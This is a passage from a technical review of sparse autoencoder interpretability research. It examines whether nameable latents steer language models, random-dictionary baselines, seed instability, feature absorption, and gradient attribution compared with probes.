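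The combined plot still helps someone choose a layer to steer, because it shows that depth matters. But it doesn't establish that a high input score is a bad sign within a given layer. That would require comparing latents from the same layer, as Kulkarni and colleagues' split does for CLIP.

The input score also doesn't measure whether a person can name the latent. Arad and colleagues' result is about whether latents promote the words they fire on, so the share of nameable latents that steer could be much higher or lower than their plot suggests.

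Even the few latents that score high on both tests may not steer as a user wants. Arad and colleagues give five examples from the 2B model, with input scores between 0.78 and 0.91 and output scores between 0.13 and 0.39. Steering with a latent for forms of "have" made the model write "been". A latent for "enter" produced "into", one for "long" produced "term", and one for "mission" produced "statement". In each case, as with "contact" and "lenses", the model repeated a word that often follows the latent's main word.

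To check whether this pattern was general, they measured how often the generated words and each latent's top token occur together in ordinary text, compared with chance. Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1 mostly generated their top token itself. On average, their word pairs occurred together less often than chance, because words seldom follow themselves. Latents with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to generate words that often appear with their top token, whatever their output score. The comparison is small, since only 100 to 200 word pairs per model had the necessary data, but it suggests that counting latents with two high scores overstates how many are good for steering toward a named concept.

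### Ninety SAEs ranked by their averages

In the ICLR 2026 version of their study, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they averaged the more familiar SAEBench interpretability and AxBench steering scores over 100 latents. They then tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steered better.

Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation. Ninety SAEs make 4,005 pairs. A pair counts as agreeing if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score, and as disagreeing if it has the lower one. Ignoring ties, the correlation is

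$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship is real, but it is too weak to be a good basis for choosing an SAE.

Some of the agreement between SAEs' average interpretability and steering scores may come from differences in sparsity. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally fall as more latents are active per token. The SAEBench test could cause part of that fall. If latents fired independently, a judge that always answers "inactive" would score about 0.67 on their sparsest SAEs, with 50 active latents per token, and 0.24 on their densest, with 820. If dense SAEs also steer badly, the two averages will agree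 across the whole set, even if interpretability has no bearing on steering.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by also calculating the correlation within groups of similar SAEs:

| SAEs grouped by | Correlation within each group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.22 to 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Architecture | −0.20 (Gated) to 0.42 (JumpReLU) | 0.26 |
| Sparsity | 0.54 with 50 active latents, −0.22 with 520, −0.05 with 820 | 0.17 |

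The relationship is weakest among SAEs of equal sparsity, where the confidence interval for the average includes zero. This is consistent with sparsity explaining part of the overall correlation. But each of these groups has only 15 SAEs, so the figures for individual groups are very uncertain.

The groups also control for less than Wang and colleagues imply when they say that they vary one factor at a time and hold the others fixed. Each group holds only one factor fixed and lets the other two vary. SAEs of equal sparsity, for example, still come from three different language models, which may differ in how easily they can be steered. The group sizes show this, since a group that differed only in sparsity would contain six SAEs and one that differed only in architecture would contain five, but the actual groups contain 15, 18 or 30.

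### What happens after selecting the best steerers

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents from each SAE that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, and measured steering again using only those latents. The correlation between interpretability and the new steering score was 0.082, with a confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.224. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best.

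An earlier figure, −0.069, is instead the correlation between interpretability and the *percentage gain* in steering score that selection brought. It comes from Wang and colleagues' October 2025 preprint. A percentage gain depends heavily on the starting score. If selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, both improve by 0.20, but the first gains 200% and the second only 100%, even though the second steers better both before and after selection.

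Since the more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher steering scores, this arithmetic would lower the correlation between interpretability and percentage gain even if those SAEs still steered better after selection. The correlation of −0.069 therefore doesn't mean that interpretable SAEs steer worse, and its confidence interval (−0.202 to 0.067) includes zero. The published version avoids the problem by using the steering score after selection.

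But the published figure doesn't establish that interpretability stops mattering among the most steerable latents either. The steering score covers only the selected latents, sometimes just a handful, while the interpretability score is still the average for all 100. To find out whether the most steerable latents are interpretable, Wang and colleagues would need to use those latents' own interpretability scores.

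The selection also makes the steering scores noisier. Wang and colleagues tried several selections for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so an SAE could rank highly because one small set of latents happened to do well. This noise pulls a correlation toward zero, so the drop from 0.298 to 0.082 may partly reflect less reliable scores.

### From averages to single latents

A correlation between SAE averages doesn't show how many latents pass both tests. Suppose two SAEs have 100 latents each. In the first, 60 latents can be named and the other 40 can steer. In the second, 30 can be named and 20 others can steer. The first SAE has the higher average on both tests, so the pair counts as agreement between the tests, even though no latent in either SAE passes both.

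Wang and colleagues also compared the scores of individual latents. Latents with high interpretability scores ranged from very weak to very strong at steering, and the top quarter by steering score covered almost the full range of interpretability scores. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, in which the latents that steered most strongly also tended to be more interpretable. Wang and colleagues call the two properties "nearly orthogonal" for single latents but give no correlation. Their description agrees with the near-independence in the CLIP dictionary.

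Their most practical test was to steer with only the 10% of latents with the highest interpretability scores. If interpretability and steerability were unrelated, the average steering score should stay about the same. The average fell by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and by 19% on Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% on Qwen 2.5 3B. On Gemma 2 2B, it fell for all five architectures. Most of the rise on Qwen came from one architecture, ReLU, whose average rose from 0.183 to 0.269.

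SAEs with higher average interpretability tended to steer better, but within the Gemma SAEs, the most interpretable latents steered worse than the rest. These findings are compatible because a property such as sparsity could improve an SAE's average interpretability and average steering without making its interpretable latents the ones that steer. The averages are also less noisy, because each covers 500 answers, while a single latent's steering score covers only five. A weak relationship could therefore appear between SAEs but not between latents.

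The wording of the latents' descriptions, unlike noise, might explain why the most interpretable latents did worse than average on Gemma. The AxBench judge rates whether an answer contains the concept in the latent's description. One latent in Wang and colleagues' set has the description "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". It would be hard to predict from this description where the latent fires, so its interpretability score is likely to be low, but many answers would seem to contain the concept. Another latent responds to the phrase "as a function of" in passages about measurement and analysis. Its firing is easy to predict, but the phrase is hard to work into an answer to an unrelated request. If this pattern is common, vague descriptions lower interpretability scores and raise steering scores, so some of the apparent conflict between interpretability and steerability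 comes from the descriptions rather than the latents.

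## What random dictionaries score on the same tests

Even an interpretability score of 0.90 means little without a null baseline, which is the score a dictionary that has learned nothing would get on the same test. The raw neurons that scored 0.173 at steering LLaVA are one such baseline, and a judge that always answers "inactive" is another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised versions of the model and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

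$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 19 randomised versions reaches the real score, $\hat{p}$ is 1/20, or 0.05. For SAEs, researchers have randomised either the dictionary or the underlying model.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and stopped part of the SAE from learning. They built three baselines:

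- **Frozen decoder.** Every decoder direction keeps its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. The SAE still learns the threshold at which the latent fires, and its decoder direction.

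They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens and compared them on three tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini used each latent's description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse probing* picks the latent that best separates texts with some concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how well a classifier can tell them apart using only that latent. *Causal editing* copies latent values from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

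The random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active per token.

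| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

At layer 12, only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but never change the intended one. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, trained and frozen SAEs all scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which gives little basis for comparing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also treats layer 12 as the informative comparison for editing.

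The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that the SAE learns, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment through training. When they raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a learned direction, the editing score fell to 0.68.

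I would therefore treat the soft-frozen SAE as a partly trained one.

 Its results show that a decoder direction only has to point roughly toward something meaningful to do well on these tests.

Interpretability depends even less on the decoder, because a latent's description is scored only on how well it predicts when the latent fires. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88. With a frozen encoder, which makes each latent's response random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

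Korznikov and colleagues' own statistics also show that "match" overstates how well the random baselines did. Over three training runs, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30. The gaps are often small, though, and a sparse probing score of 0.69 alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect that the decoder directions were random. The team presents the work as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

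None of the tests measures whether a single latent steers the model toward the concept it is named for, since causal editing learns which latents to transfer and can use many at once. For vision, the team only inspected example images from CLIP. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 looked more coherent than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

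Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so an ideal SAE would have one latent per feature.

In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%.

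An SAE can reconstruct the data well here because common features account for most of the activity. With the frequencies the team used, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all feature activations. An SAE that finds only these can reconstruct much of the data, and missing a feature that appears once in 100,000 samples barely increases its reconstruction error.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the BatchTopK SAE did even worse when every feature was equally common. It recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, yet explained about 67% of the variance. A large dictionary can approximate an activation even when its directions are wrong. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given activation, and subtracting the component along it removes about 12% of the activation's squared length. Repeating this 20 times,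 with the best direction each time, would leave less than a tenth of the squared length. An SAE's encoder can't search this thoroughly, but a less thorough search is enough to explain 67% of the variance.

The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the equally common features, so SAEs don't always fail. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. The TopK SAE also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. But on Gemma's real activations, frozen versions of it were still competitive with the trained one, so its success on synthetic data may not carry over.

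### Readable latents from an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAE normally and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Such a model has learned nothing about language, so its activations can't contain learned concepts.

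Fuzzing scores for 100 latents from each SAE overlapped between the trained and randomised versions of the largest model. Among small models, the randomised versions scored lower, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that "Tuesday" never had the same representation twice. Scores fell to near chance, so the judge wasn't accepting just any description.

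A random network with ordinary inputs keeps the connection between a token and its vector. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an SAE can find them again. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in full-sized models.

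They did find that latents from randomised models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while later-layer latents in trained models fired on a wider variety, as more abstract latents would. The average score hides this difference because a latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is very easy to describe and can therefore score as well as one for a complex idea. Reporting how many different tokens activate each latent would show it.

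A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says that interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accept the results but attribute them partly to the scoring pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found learned computation, not that SAEs trained on real models fail to find any.

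### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE uncovered a fixed set of units in the model, training it again should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

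Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training, and ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones.

Shared latents had higher interpretability scores on average, but some unshared ones were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining the SAE would produce the same latent. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of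 the model's features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and an average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their criterion was looser because it compared only decoder directions, and their model and dictionary were smaller. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Random directions in a space that large practically never have a cosine of 0.7, so the recurring latents can't be left over from random initialisation.

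The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. If the model stores something in a plane, SAEs may divide that plane differently in each run, just as differently angled pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface equally well. The individual latents would then be arbitrary, but the region could still be meaningful.

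### What the baselines leave open

The best-supported explanation is that the tests are too easy. A latent can pass an interpretability test by detecting a single token, and among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a probing concept by chance. Heap and colleagues' results also support a second explanation, that readable structure in text survives in the activations of an untrained model. Both explanations can be true, because a test is too easy if structure in the text is enough to pass it.

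It is harder to show that SAEs miss the model's own units. The synthetic test shows that they can miss known features, but it assumes that features are independent and point in random directions. Many latents also depend on the training seed, so they aren't unique, but a model that stores information in planes may have no unique set of units to find.

Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025). They edited a few latents to control how a model works out which person in a sentence receives something, and a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. In both studies, the researchers knew in advance what the model should represent,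 so they didn't have to rely on a judge finding a plausible description.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to predictions about clinical trials, also reports a clear gap between SAE latents and a random dictionary. On one interpretability measure, the latents scored 46%, the model's neurons 25% and the random dictionary 20%. But this dictionary was a fixed random projection with no trained part, so it was easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines. For some purposes, an untrained dictionary can be enough. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect traces of fine-tuning in a model, and the one random dictionary it tried detected them too.

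A random dictionary can also score higher than a trained one for uninteresting reasons. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a threshold. The trained SAE had 328, and replacing its decoder with random directions reduced this to 225. Replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because a random encoder activates nearly every latent.

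Researchers usually measure a latent's effect by ablating it at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the dictionary, which complicates comparisons of individual latents across dictionaries. He trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, two of them soft-frozen, and the token was the same in any two SAEs for only 13.9% of latents. Differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects, and this share fell to about zero when he measured every SAE at the same tokens.

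Steering also needs a suitable null baseline. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) warns that a random vector of the same length as the steering vector is almost certain to point away from the activations a model normally produces, so adding it might disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to any concept. The paper's alternative is to add the decoder directions of 20 other working latents from the same SAE at the same positions and strength. In a steering test, this would show whether a latent moves the output toward its own label more than those other latents do.

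## Why a latent that can be named may not steer

Bad names and noisy tests explain some of the weak relationship between naming and steering, but probably not all of it, because steering barely improved when Wu and colleagues gave each concept a latent that detected it well. Other explanations concern the model, the dictionary and the edit itself, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

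### Early latents describe the input

A latent's role depends on its layer. Arad and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the layers between.

A likely reason is that early layers extract the meaning of the text, while late layers use it to form a prediction. Few layers follow a latent near the end, so its effect on the output stays close to what its decoder direction promotes. Arad and colleagues cite a similar pattern in neurons, in which the ones that promote a coherent set of next tokens appear after about the model's halfway point.

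The pattern is clear in both sizes of Gemma 2, but Arad and colleagues did not test other model families. The output score may also make the pattern look stronger than it is, because an early latent can score near zero and still strongly affect tokens outside its logit-lens list, as the "primary" latent did.

Latents at similar depths also vary a good deal in how well they steer. When Arad and colleagues steered only with latents from late layers, the average continuation contained about 0.8 promoted tokens. Keeping only the late latents with the highest output scores raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4.

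### What natural text cannot reveal

Researchers often choose a latent to edit because it is active when the model shows some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this kind of evidence generally cannot establish what the edit will do.

An example with two coordinates illustrates their argument. Suppose the second coordinate of the activation is 0 on every natural prompt. In model A, the output equals the first coordinate. In model B, it equals the first coordinate plus ten times the second. The two models give the same output on every natural prompt, so any score computed from their activations and outputs on those prompts is the same. But adding 1 to the second coordinate changes nothing in model A and raises the output by 10 in model B. In a third model, with −10 in place of 10, the same edit would lower the output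 by 10.

Guo and colleagues prove that if an edit moves the activation in a direction along which it never varies across natural prompts, the observed data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The result applies to correlations, differences between class averages, statistical tests and the coefficients of linear probes. It should also apply to interpretability scores, which compare a description with activations without using the model's output.

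It is harder to say how often real edits leave the observed directions. In the groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues tested, nearly all of the average steering edit lay outside those directions. But each group had at most eleven prompts, which can vary along no more than ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so almost any edit would have given that result.

The proof also assumes that a researcher sees only activations and outputs. Someone with access to the model's weights can calculate how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues use this to define an edit's *intervention attribution*:

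$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

H is the model's activation at every token after the first, Δ(H) is the edit, and F(H) is the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which F changes with each coordinate of H. Multiplying the gradient by the edit and averaging over prompts estimates the edit's effect. This estimate takes one backward pass per prompt.

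### Three sources of error in a correlation

To compare this with evidence from co-occurrence, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, which relates the output to the strength of a latent's direction at the final token. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average edit gives a predicted effect, ρ. Its difference from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The *Stein residual*, s, arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose the activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is the cube of the activation. A straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. For an edit of size 1, the probe predicts an effect of 1 and the attribution is 3.

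The *omitted-variable term*, c, arises when two things change together in natural text but the edit changes only one of them. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, yet editing only that coordinate has no effect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE trained on text in which gender and profession are strongly correlated. Edits to one of its latents might fail on text where the correlation does not hold.

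The *edit-gradient covariance*, e, arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it. This can happen with ablation, which removes more from a latent that fires strongly, but not with steering by a fixed vector. Suppose the activation x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes x by −1 on average, and the probe's slope is ½, so the probe predicts an output change of −½. But ablation changes x only on the prompts where x is 2. The output's slope there is 1, so the attribution, averaged over all prompts, is −1.

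In this last example, the probe happens to be right. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −½. The attribution is twice the actual change because the curve flattens as x falls from 2 to 0. Attribution is reliable only when the gradient stays roughly constant throughout the edit.

### The "Turkish" example

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 2 9B and prompts about countries' languages. They ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical method that measures how important each latent is for predicting the output and accounts for correlations among latents. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. The table gives the probability of the correct answer before and after ablating the latent ranked first and the one ranked 23rd.

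| Prompt | Answer | Unedited | Without 1st-ranked latent | Without 23rd-ranked latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Turkey, people commonly speak | Turkish | 34.9% | 35.3% | 40.3% |
| Most people in Lebanon speak | Arabic | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| Italy's most widely spoken language is | Italian | 62.2% | 62.1% | 62.9% |

On the Turkey prompt, ablating the first-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked one, but it hardly affected the answer. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent made "Turkish" more likely, so that latent had been suppressing that answer. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 respectively, in standardised units of log-probability, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

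The example is an illustration and provides little evidence of how often this happens. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, and it was the only case that qualified. The effect is also much smaller on the other two prompts.

### How well each method predicts real edits

The broader tests cover GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. For latents with large probe coefficients, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the response to a small steering edit, depending on the model. The attribution matched the response almost exactly.

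When Guo and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. The probe was correct in 17% to 35% of them. It scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing because it reads only the final token. If a latent is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a miss.

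Excluding cases where either prediction was negligible gives a fairer comparison. In the remaining 331 pairs of a latent and a task, the probe and the attribution had the same sign in 217, or about 66%. The probe therefore often fails to detect an edit's effect, and when it does detect one, it predicts the direction poorly. Averaging over all tokens instead of reading only the last one removed nearly all the missed effects, but the probe's sign still differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe.

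The choice of method also affects which latents a researcher would edit. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten latents per task and ablated them on other prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the 95% confidence interval for the average difference includes zero, and FDFI's sets had larger effects on average on Gemma 2 2B. The test favors attribution because it measures ablation effects, and attribution selects latents by their predicted ablation effects.

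These results are strong evidence that a latent's co-occurrence with a correct answer is a poor guide to the effect of editing it. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) also argues that researchers should use gradients from the output to choose latents for steering. However, Guo and colleagues measured the probability of a correct answer. They didn't score the latents' names or check whether steered text expressed the named concept, so the link to naming rests on the theoretical argument.

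### When the dictionary divides a concept badly

An SAE may not give a concept a single latent, even when the model uses that concept in a simple way. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem for interpretation, since both latents are easy to recognise. But someone who ablates only the lowercase latent to remove the model's knowledge of words starting with L will leave its knowledge of the capitalised ones intact.

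Absorption, the problem that kept the "female words" latent from firing on "Lily", is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another latent, specific to "short", fired in its place.

The "short" latent also supplied the first-letter information in place of the main latent. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant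 effect.

The sparsity penalty encourages a single latent to combine two features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each contributing 1 to the model's activation when the word is "short". With a separate latent for each, the latent activations add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can produce the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

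Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

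The toy result suggests that absorption affects some edits more than others. The general latent kept the correct decoder direction, so adding that direction should still steer toward "starts with S". Ablating the general latent would have no effect on "short", because the latent is already inactive there. Steering with the "short" latent would also push the model toward words that start with S, which a reader wouldn't expect from the latent's name. There is strong evidence that absorption occurs, but Chanin and colleagues tested first-letter knowledge, not steered text, so it is unknown how much absorption contributes to low steering scores.

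A latent can also match a feature's direction and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports this for up to 77% of the features recovered by a degraded SAE and 9% of those recovered by an excellent one. The difference suggests that a better SAE would remove much of the problem, but not all of it.

### Edits outside the normal range

Steering often pushes a latent far above its normal range, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Later layers did not learn to process such activations and may respond to them quite differently than to small edits.

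Part of the reason is normalisation, which rescales the activation before a later layer reads it. If the original activation x is perpendicular to a decoder direction of length 1, then after adding s times that direction and rescaling to length 1, the part that came from x has length

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + s^2}}$$

This is 0.71 when the edit is as large as the original activation, but only 0.20 when the edit is five times as large, so little of the prompt is then left for later layers to use. That would help explain why strong steering makes a model repeat itself, and why making the edit even stronger may add nothing.

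Guo and colleagues measured how well attributions, which predict the effects of small edits, hold up as the edits grow. With an edit as large as a latent's maximum activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times the maximum, the actual response per unit of steering differed from the attribution by more than half for most latents. The latent with the largest attribution also had the largest response in all 28 combinations of model and task for small edits, but in only 16 at the maximum activation and 5 at five times the maximum. Choosing a latent at random would be right in about 3 of the 28.

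A latent that works well in a small edit may therefore be a poor choice for a large one. The evidence for this is good, but it isn't specific to latents with clear names. Latents that otherwise steer well, such as the one for "hair", also steer poorly when the edit is too strong.

Later layers might also compensate for an edit. If a model has two ways of working out that people in Turkey speak Turkish, ablating a latent involved in one of them could make the other contribute more, so the answer would barely change. The latent would look unimportant even though the model normally uses it.

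This explanation has much weaker support, because neither Guo and colleagues nor Arad and colleagues tested it. One result is compatible with it. When Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents on the prompt about Italy, both ablations made "Italian" less likely, although the summed gradients predicted the opposite. But these edits were much larger than removing one latent, so a curved response could produce the same reversal. A direct test would hold the later layers' contributions at their original values during the edit, then compare the result with that of the same edit in an ordinary run. Any difference would show how much those layers had counteracted or amplified the edit.

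### Effects that change with the context

A latent can also have a strong effect that differs from one prompt to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure this. On each prompt where a latent is active, they run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, once with the latent and once without it, and record the change in every token's logit. They then scale these changes to length 1, so that only their direction matters. If $v_i$ is the direction for prompt i and there are n prompts, the average agreement is

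$$C_{ray} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

The result is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the logits in the same direction, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues call a highly consistent effect a *directed ray*. If a latent doesn't have one, they look for other patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few dimensions. They classify effects without a clear pattern as diffuse or undefined.

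They expected the answer to depend on what a latent does. A *value-like* latent carries fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* latent supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Copying promotes "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a latent that helps with copying may not push the output in any single direction.

Hoang and colleagues looked for both kinds in three SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. To find pointer-like latents, they selected those active on at least 90% of examples in a task that involved copying, labelling, applying made-up rules or translating. This produced 239 cases, counting a latent once for each task in which it qualified. Only 3 had a directed ray, and another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions. The other 233 were diffuse or undefined.

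These latents still affected the model's accuracy. Ablating nine of them together in the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

For value-like latents, Hoang and colleagues used a method that finds latents involved in changing a city's country without changing facts such as its language. The table covers the latents that were active on enough prompts to analyse.

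| SAE | Latents analysed | Directed ray | Few dimensions | Diffuse or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% | 61.5% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% | 69.2% |

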